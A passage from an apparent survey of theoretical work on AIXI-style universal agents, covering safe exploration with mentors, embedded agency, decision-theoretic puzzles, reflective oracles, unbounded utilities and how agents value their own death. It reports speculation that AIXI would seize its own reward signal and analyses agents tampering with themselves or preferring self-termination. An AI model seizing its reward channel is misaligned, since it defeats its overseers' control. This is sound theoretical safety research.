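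Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 mazes where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its mentor, while deferring to the mentor at about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. However, they could not draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the experiment shows the value of a well-informed mentor more than the merits of one exploration rule over another.

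Vanessa Kosoy had earlier obtained a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting, a fully observable environment with finitely many states. Her agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. Its total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This method fails in general environments, where an agent may never encounter the same state twice.

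### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent more cautious. At each step, the agent lists its hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the listed hypotheses.

In the lever problem with p = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever and expects 0.9 per step. If β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent's list includes the bad lever, so it values a pull at 0 and keeps the safe 0.5. If β = 0.8, the list contains only the good lever, and the agent pulls. For β of at least one half, it pulls only if p is above β.

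Such an agent explores very little on its own, so it too has a mentor. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. An agent that refuses to pull the lever may therefore defer to a mentor who would pull it.

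Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its probability of asking goes to zero. They assume that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that observed rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Their safety theorem is that, for a suitable set of hypotheses and a high enough β, the agent will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never cause an event that has not happened before. Its designers do not need to describe the event in advance, which matters if they can't list everything that might go wrong.

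The theorem does not prevent the mentor from causing the event. It also applies equally to disasters and useful discoveries, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent may leave it to its mentor to try something beneficial for the first time. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable to compute and hope that practical approximations will preserve its caution.

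## Agents that are part of the world they predict (2009 to 2026)

All the agents above, curious or pessimistic, choose their actions from outside the environment, so nothing in it can affect the process by which they choose. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. A real agent runs on a machine that its own actions might break and that other people might copy or predict.

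AIXI could not run on such a machine. Its mixture covers environments that programs can approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than those environments. AIXI's hypotheses would therefore generally exclude a world that contains AIXI, but the theorems about learning assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. This causes problems when the agent can damage itself, when copies or predictors of it exist, and when it meets other agents as capable as itself.

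### Damage to the machine that computes the agent

One participant in the 2011 discussion thought that AIXI would almost certainly seize control of its own reward signal, and that in nearly all the remaining cases it would take itself apart with its own mining claws. The worry about the claws arises because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read actions and return percepts. One such program might simulate a robot, including the computer in its chest, but send AIXI's actions straight to the motors. If a rock crushes the simulated computer, the motors still respond to AIXI's actions, because those actions never came from that computer. Another program might be identical except that all reward ends when the computer breaks. Both programs fit everything the agent has seen as long as the real computer is intact.

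The agent's caution then depends on the prior. Suppose that safe work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and that a risky action gives 1 once but crushes the computer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the current step carries 1 per cent of the remaining weight. If p is the probability that crushing the computer ends all reward, and rewards otherwise continue at 0.5, the risky action is worth 0.01 + 0.495·(1 − p). This exceeds the 0.5 from safe work whenever p is below about 1 per cent. AIXI can therefore represent its own destruction as a trap like any other. Leaving aside the view that the mixture's missing probability stands for death, nothing in AIXI's definition makes it expect to be destroyed.

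Tampering is harder to represent. Suppose an action leaves the computer running but replaces its program with one that always chooses badly. AIXI's rule takes a maximum over every future action, so AIXI values each plan as if it will still be there to carry it out. A hypothesis can represent the change only indirectly, as a world that stops responding to the agent's actions.

The obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as more data to predict. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, without proving it, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to check. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole string of alternating actions and percepts. After a history h, its forecast for the next percept if it takes action a is

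ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h, a)·ν(e | h, a),

where w(ν | h, a) is proportional to w(ν)·ν(h, a), and it takes the action with the highest expected reward under these forecasts. In AIXI, only percepts change the weights. In joint AIXI, actions change them too. If two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gave the action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, then merely considering that action moves their weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

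Joint AIXI is still not one of its own hypotheses, because it picks actions by maximising and does not sample them from its mixture. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about which actions it takes, so they let an adversary choose them. In their test environment, the reward bit copies the agent's action bit. Lattimore and colleagues had constructed a sequence of doubled bits in which Solomonoff's mixture keeps giving the repeated bit too little probability. If the adversary takes its actions from this sequence, the joint mixture's probability for all the rewards so far tends to zero. For instance, giving the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on 100 occasions would be enough to reduce the total to about 1 in 38,000. The probability that AIXI's own mixture gives these rewards never falls below the weight it assigns to the copying environment. The joint mixture therefore does not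 dominate AIXI's, and Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's does not dominate the joint one either.

Learning is restored, at least in part, if the joint mixture is rescaled to leave out the probability that the sequence stops. In every deterministic environment, and for any actions, the rescaled probability of the correct percept then approaches 1. Whether anything similar holds in noisy environments is an open problem.

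These theorems are about prediction. They do not show that joint AIXI would damage itself or otherwise behave badly, since its own choices may never form the adversary's sequence. When it plans, it still assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, even if its hypotheses predict that an altered machine will act differently.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, so the world can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

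### Twins, boxes and a coin toss

Another participant in the 2011 discussion argued that AIXI has serious weaknesses even in a computable universe, because it accounts only for how its reward depends on its own action, and not for other places where the same decision occurs.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives an agent 0.25 more than cooperating, whatever its twin does. But identical agents in identical situations make the same choice, so either both get 0.75 or both get 0.25. The participant expected two AIXI agents to defect.

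AIXI might cooperate or defect, depending on its prior. Its hypotheses include a very short program in which the other player's move always equals AIXI's own. If this program has weight m and the rest of the weight is on "the other player always defects", the expected payoff is 0.75·m for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting, so AIXI cooperates if m is above 1/3. A long run of mutual defection fits both programs equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior set it.

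The participant made the same point about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. AIXI's decision depends on how much weight it gives to programs in which the payoff follows from the choice, relative to programs in which the contents are already fixed. The participant saw no reason why AIXI should reliably take only the opaque box.

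In counterfactual mugging, a harder problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that commits before the toss to paying expects to gain $4,950. But once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100, so AIXI, which updates on what it has seen, refuses.

The proposed remedy was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had introduced in 2009. Under this theory, an agent chooses its whole strategy before taking any observation into account. One participant expected an updateless version of AIXI to be straightforward, while another had tried to write one and given up. They found at least one obstacle, which is that if a world contains several instances of the agent that receive different rewards, there is no single reward for the strategy to maximise.

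### Causal and evidential rules for a series of decisions

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what the two main philosophical answers to Newcomb's problem recommend when an agent acts repeatedly. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, such as the contents of the box or a fact about the agent, which may influence both the agent's actions and what it observes. The rules differ in the belief about s that the agent uses to judge an action a:

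- Causal: Σ_s μ(s | h)·μ(e | s, h, a)
- Evidential: Σ_s μ(s | h, a)·μ(e | s, h, a)

The causal agent keeps its present belief about s, because its action cannot change s. The evidential agent uses the belief about s that it would have after learning that it had taken action a.

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs 1 per cent of the time, then under the evidential rule taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. A causal agent that thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty values these choices at $500,000 and $501,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more to it whatever it believes about the box. The two rules disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Because this threshold is so low, Everitt and colleagues argue that similar problems are fairly common, for example when employers try to predict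 whether an applicant is trustworthy.

The toxoplasmosis problem, by contrast, favours the causal agent. A parasite makes people ill, which lowers their utility by 10, and also makes them more inclined to pet cats. Petting a kitten adds 1. Half the population is infected, and 80 per cent of infected people but only 20 per cent of healthy ones pet a kitten when they can. The evidential agent treats petting as a sign of infection, so it values petting at −7 and leaving the kitten alone at −2. The causal agent values these options at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten.

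When there are several decisions, the evidential rule has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans for later as evidence. The causal rule has only one version, because an agent that regards its actions as interventions learns nothing from them about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three types of agent.

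| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Opaque box only | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a binding contract on offer | Refuses it, opaque box only | Refuses it, opaque box only | Signs it, opaque box only |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look inside first | Avoids looking, opaque box only | Avoids looking, opaque box only | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
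| Toxoplasmosis | Leaves the kitten | Leaves the kitten | Pets it |
| Toxoplasmosis, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor | Skips the doctor | Sees the doctor |

The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 for taking both boxes. If a causal agent can sign before the prediction, it pays the $300,000 to stop itself from following its own rule later, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it.

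The evidential agents have a similar problem. Once they have seen what is in the opaque box, their choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so they take both boxes. Looking therefore lowers the action-evidential agent's expected payoff from $990,000 to $501,000. It lowers the policy-evidential agent's to $11,000, because that agent also counts its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. Either agent would pay a large sum to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

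When a doctor is available, whose treatment lowers utility by 4, the policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one as a sign of good health. It therefore values staying at home at about −3.5 and stays. The action-evidential agent does not count its plan as evidence, so it values staying at home at about −4.3 and goes to the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that takes both boxes does poorly, because they judge an agent by whether it wins, meaning whether it gets the most utility. By that standard, the causal rule fails in the Newcomb problems and the evidential rules fail in the toxoplasmosis ones. Defenders of the causal rule reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so giving up $1,000 gains the agent nothing. On this view, the predictor rewards people who choose irrationally, and ending up poorer doesn't show that someone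 made a mistake. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

Whether AIXI fails in these problems therefore depends on which decision theory one accepts. Defecting against a twin is a mistake under evidential decision theory but correct under causal decision theory. Whether refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging is a failure is even more disputed. An agent following any of these three rules would also refuse, because each rule evaluates the rest of a plan given what the agent has already seen. The refusal counts as a failure only if one thinks an agent should stick to the strategy it would have chosen before the toss.

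AIXI is neither causal nor evidential. Its rule needs the probability of each percept for each action, and Everitt and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which probability to use. If AIXI played Newcomb's problem many times and tried both choices, it would see a million dollars follow one of them and almost never the other, and its mixture would give more weight to programs in which the choice brings the payoff. If it met many kittens, with a new chance of infection each time that had no effect on its choices, it would learn that petting them is harmless. The disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory matters most when the agent gets only one attempt.

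Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Their model also leaves out the link between two copies of the same program, because that link is purely logical, not causal. They note that nobody had yet explicitly formalised updateless decision theory.

### Two equally clever players

The third difficulty arises even if nobody copies or predicts the agent perfectly. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, do not know each other's strategies, and learn about them by Bayes' rule. They assumed that each player maximises expected reward and has a prior containing a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Under these assumptions, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies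 while the others keep theirs.

The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where it holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any beliefs about such an opponent is another strategy of the same kind, so two Bayesian players can each include the other's strategy among those they consider possible. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the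 best replies to beliefs about that class.

Solomonoff's mixture does not solve this problem. Suppose two players, A and B, repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. Each player predicts the other's next choice with a mixture over all computable strategies, then picks the side more likely to win that round.

Suppose A's choices form a computable sequence. B's mixture then gives that sequence positive weight, so B mispredicts A only finitely many times and wins every later round. From then on, B's choices are the opposites of A's, so they are computable too. But then A also mispredicts B only finitely many times and wins every later round. They cannot both win the same round, so A's choices are not computable, and the same argument applies to B's.

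Neither player's hypotheses therefore include the other player. The guarantee about log loss still holds, but this contest has a fixed stake on every round, which makes it like Game 3, where that guarantee may not help. Yudkowsky had attributed the sequences that cause trouble in Game 3 to "devilish" environments, but two ordinary universal predictors produce uncomputable sequences for each other just by playing to win.

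Showing the players each other's programs does not help. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider a single round between two deterministic machines that know each other's source code. If B can work out that A will play heads, B plays tails, but if A can work that out, A plays tails too. If each runs the other's program to predict its move, both run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the same oracle.

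### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this problem with a different kind of oracle, called a reflective oracle. It takes a number p and a program T, which may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that T prints 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

That exception is enough to avoid the liar paradox. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, and print 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always print 1, and the answer would again be wrong. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with probability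 exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may give either answer.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected rewards, each between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, suppose B shows heads with probability q. With heads as action 1, A's program prints 1 with probability q. If q were above 1/2, A would always show heads, so B would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, A would always show tails, so B would always show heads and q would be 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and by the same reasoning A also shows heads half the time.

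This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that when such agents play a game once, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly, and that every equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents are causal reasoners, so both defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

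Leike and colleagues used these oracles to close the class of hypotheses, starting from every program that can consult the oracle. Where a program might print nothing, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so each program yields a proper measure. An oracle program can compute the universal mixture over all these environments, so the mixture is itself in the class. An oracle program can also compute a best policy for any environment in the class. An ordinary program that compares two equally good actions may run forever without establishing that they are equal, but the oracle can settle a tie at random. An agent that maximises reward under the mixture can therefore be part of an environment that another such agent considers, and each has a grain of truth about the other.

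Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can make successive guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have settled. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples of 2^−k. It checks them for contradictions by running the programs the questions are about for k steps, then extends them to the next question, and backtracks if no extension is consistent. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely often. It follows that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle.

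A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play if the players have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues let two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, and the second could win every round by learning the pattern. But with suitable dogmatic priors, both expect zero reward forever if they deviate, so neither does. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, then in any computable game the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others approaches 1. They may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they have no chance to learn about those.

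Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2016 authors, revised the work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They point out that the 2016 paper claimed Kalai and Lehrer's result for players who know the game, but neither proved it nor built the class of strategies it needs. The 2016 paper also wrongly said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. In a known repeated game, it is enough that a player's beliefs never rule out something that has a positive chance of happening, but in an unknown game those beliefs must give positive weight to the true environment itself.

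Wyeth and colleagues meet the weaker condition by constructing a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every other strategy in it. A player who models each opponent as ζ can learn any strategy in the class. If all the players do this and maximise expected reward, then with probability one their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the players' choices should come to look like tosses of two fair coins. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, since nothing requires a Bayesian to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when two actions are equally good. All the strategies are limit-computable.

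The result requires every player to have the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibrium arises naturally only to the extent that this assumption is natural. Wyeth and Hutter regard the version of AIXI built on these oracles as an excellent approach to embedded agents. This agent belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's. They add that it still has unlimited computing power and that nobody knows how it would handle improving itself.

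### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that can model others as clever as itself might still treat its own choice as independent of theirs. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents beliefs about whole universes, each of which determines the agent's own behaviour as well as everything around it. Such an agent predicts both its next action and its next percept, and can treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

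In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this agent expects its copy to make the same decision, so it cooperates. The copy doesn't have to be exact. With the payoffs above, if the other player makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 0.75·q and defecting is worth 1 − 0.75·q, so cooperating is better when q is above 2/3. The agent doesn't need to see the other's program, because it can infer the similarity from its model of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues mention, as examples of similar agents, AI systems built from the same base model and agents that have separately arrived at similar solutions to one task.

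They prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. A universal version of the agents, which uses reflective oracles and a prior that favours simple universes, satisfies this condition. They also prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

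None of this guarantees cooperation in general. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the universe takes 100. A universe with two copies of the agent needs little more than 1,100 bits, and one with a second, unrelated agent of the same size needs about 2,100. The prior therefore strongly favours the copy over any particular unrelated agent, but there may be around 2^1000 unrelated agents of that size, and together they could have about as much weight as the copy. Having some information about the other player falls far short of the two-in-three chance that cooperation requires here. The equilibrium also depends on the agents' beliefs, and agents that always defect may never get evidence that they are alike. Finally, the agents reason evidentially, so a defender of the causal rule would say that they cooperate for a bad reason, just as the evidential agent leaves the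 kitten alone for a bad reason.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which does not require any of an agent's hypotheses to describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. The agent can therefore believe, for example, that every even bit repeats the one before without having any view about the odd bits, and that belief can be true even in a world too complicated for the agent to model. However, the agent is guaranteed only the worst-case reward. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's 2021 extension, hypotheses also cover which computations the universe runs, so the agent can consider whether its own computation is among them. Wyeth and Hutter group this theory with updateless decision theory as more extreme departures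 from AIXI than the variants they study.

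## How the agent values endings and unbounded stakes (2007 to 2025)

An agent, whether inside or outside its world, compares actions by averaging the value of their results over many hypotheses. A predictor's average always exists, because no hypothesis can give a symbol a probability above 1. An agent's average may not exist if outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad. The agent also has to decide what the mixture's missing probability is worth, which hardly matters to a predictor. Hutter's AIXI avoids the first problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its discount weights have a finite total. It handles the second by giving no further reward to histories that end. With other choices of rewards, discounting or the value of endings, the same prior can leave the agent unable to compare its options, or make it prefer to stop existing.

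### When the stakes grow faster than the prior shrinks

A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events. Suppose an agent has hypotheses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the n-th a weight of 2^−n. If the n-th hypothesis predicts a utility of n, the weighted average is 2, and if it predicts 1.5^n, the average is 3. But if it predicts 2^n, each hypothesis adds 1 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit.

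Under a universal prior, no such growth rate is safe, because a short program can describe an enormous number. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved this for an agent that chooses one input to an unknown function. As de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed, if the utility function is computable, expected utilities converge exactly when it is bounded. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly, under three conditions:

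- The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the environment's own code.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of percepts.
- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can find finite beginnings of percept sequences that guarantee a utility of at least any chosen number, however the sequence continues.

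The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. The proof turns each program that prints a number m into an environment that repeats everything the agent has seen and then supplies percepts worth at least m. The first condition guarantees a computable f such that the environments built from the first n programs each have weight at least 1/f(n). Whenever B(n) exceeds f(n), one of these environments has a utility above f(n), so it adds more than 1 to the average. This happens infinitely often, so the sum cannot converge.

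More data would not help, because these environments agree with everything the agent has observed, so their weights never fall. A steeper computable penalty would not help either. In de Blanc's example, the i-th program gets a weight proportional to 2^−i. A 20-bit program, roughly the millionth on the list, has a weight of about 2^−1,000,000 instead of 2^−20, and the sum still diverges.

The differences between policies also diverge if the environments in the proof are given a few more instructions that make the payoff depend on a particular action. Without these instructions, the payoff is the same whatever the agent does, so the environments cancel when it compares two policies.

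### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, had posed the same problem as a story. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, which has one more arrow than the number in Wei Dai's version of Berry's paradox. The threat could be real only in a complicated world, so its prior probability might be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. But even if the number of people were only a googolplex, 10^(10^100), multiplying by 10^−301 would reduce the exponent by just 301, so an agent that values each life equally would pay the five dollars.

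The stranger might instead kill the people if the agent pays. In a follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that this possibility would cancel the original threat only if the two probabilities were almost exactly equal, and nothing in the prior makes them so. With a googolplex lives at stake, even a difference in the googolth decimal place would matter.

He also distinguishes the problem from ordinary gambles with high stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the story offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. Any hypothesis that takes more than about 60 bits to describe has a weight below 1 in 10^18, so the usual penalty for complexity can offset a payoff of that size.

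### What each way out costs

de Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution. Suppose that saving N lives has a utility of N/(N + 10^10), which never reaches 1. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the agent refuses the stranger whenever the probability of the offer being genuine is below about 10^−13. In return, it must accept that very large numbers of lives add almost nothing. It would rather save 10^12 lives for certain, with a utility of 0.99, than take a 98 per cent chance of saving a googolplex.

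Discounting limits the total value of a long future. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 0.99^t and no reward exceeds 1, the total is at most 100. But discounting does not limit the size of a reward promised for the next step, so the agent also needs a cap on each reward. The agent will also neglect distant consequences, since a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 times as much as the same reward now.

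Other proposals change the prior. In 2007, Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory or running time, but doubted that such hypotheses are less likely to be true. The penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising hypotheses in which one person has influence over many others. Only a few people among N can each control what happens to all the others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be of the order of 1/N. Multiplying this probability by N lives cancels the N, so naming a larger number no longer gives an advantage. Yudkowsky calls the reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

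He objects that the agent may then be unable to recognise a real opportunity. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, and no experience could supply that much, because a brain malfunction that faked the experience would always be more likely. The agent would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity's choices could affect a googolplex future people. Stakes the size of the visible universe don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of around 10^−68 for being among the people on whom 10^80 future centuries of life depend, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome.

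Even with the penalty, the agent might give five dollars to a stranger who tears open the sky. If seeing this favours the stranger's story by a billion to one, the expected benefit of paying rises to about a billion lives, whatever number the stranger names. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring the evidence, but he is uneasy about an agent that pays while considering the claim almost certainly false.

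The sum converges if the prior combines a leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. A hypothesis with weight 2^−K/N and N lives at stake then adds 2^−K, and these terms total at most 1. The leverage penalty alone is not enough, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds 1 for every N. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined prior, which violates his first condition. To calculate a lower bound on a hypothesis's weight, a program would need an upper bound on the number of people in the world the hypothesis describes, and no program can find one in every case.

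However, the combined penalty weakens the guarantee for prediction. The bound on regret against such a hypothesis rises from K to K + log₂ N bits, which adds 266 bits when N is 10^80 and 3.3 × 10^100 bits when N is a googolplex. Yudkowsky offered the combination as his best idea so far and called the problem wide open.

de Blanc lists three further options. The agent could consider fewer environments, at the price of universality. It could value things in the world instead of its perceptions of them, in which case his theorem no longer applies but the sum may still diverge. Or it could have an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it perceives. He states that this function is unbounded but has a finite expected value. That is correct for the weights in his example, but not for weights of exactly 2^−K, under which the average complexity is infinite.

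### When there is no next observation

Bounded rewards still leave the question of endings. Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall,

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a),

as the probability that the agent dies after taking action a. Without a percept, the agent has no new history to respond to, so it never acts again.

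They compare this with a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can never leave and that always produces the same percept. For every environment with missing probability, they construct one in which that probability leads to such a state. If the state gives a reward of 0, every policy has the same value in both environments. Value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, so a history that has ended adds nothing, just like one that continues with rewards of 0. The agent thus treats an ending as worth 0, although nobody has assigned it a reward.

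Adding a constant to every reward usually leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the constant does not change the value of an ending. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has three choices: safe work, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step; risky work, which gives 0.8 but has a 10 per cent chance of ending everything at each step; or ending everything immediately. The table shows the value of each choice before and after subtracting 1 from every reward.

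| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Rewards from −1 to 0, and a death state that gives −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Risky work | 0.38 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| End at once | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first column, the agent prefers safe work. In the second, it ends everything immediately, and would choose the risky work if it couldn't. The third column adds an explicit death state whose reward shifts along with the others, which restores the original order of preference.

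Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives nonnegative rewards avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. They also prove that if the rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

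An agent learning about its environment can never observe its own death. Suppose the true environment has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the mixture also contains an otherwise identical version that never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky version against the safe one by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps the odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, since only about one agent in 23,000 would survive that long in the risky environment. But those survivors become confident that they are safe while still facing the same 1 per cent risk at each step.

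Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk. They write that it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", because its beliefs about other actions need not change. For example, if it thinks jumping off a cliff would kill it, it never jumps and so never gets evidence to the contrary.

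### Does missing probability mean death?

Sterkenburg sees a tension between the death reading and the claim that a string of bits can encode any learning problem. He asks why, if that claim is true, the string shouldn't also encode the possible end of the universe. The explicit death state in the table does something similar, and its designers choose the value of death instead of leaving it at 0 by default.

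Cole Wyeth's informal post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* argues against interpreting the end of a sequence as the agent's death. In Wyeth's view, a program that stops printing represents a model that has stopped making predictions, even though the world may continue. The mixture predicts that a sequence will end mainly after histories with short descriptions, many of which are unrelated to anything that could destroy the agent. AIXI might also expect its machinery to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. It could predict a blank screen, or a world in which its actions no longer have any effect.

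### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop this alternative in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They treat a semimeasure ν as the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least the probability ν gives it. The probability missing after a history x may be divided among continuations of x in any proportions.

To calculate an expected utility from such a set, they use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

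∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

For each level b, ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that utility is guaranteed to reach b. Probability missing after x counts towards a level only if every continuation of x reaches it. If u can be negative, one adds the integral of ν(u ≥ b) − 1 over all negative b. For bounded utilities, the result is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

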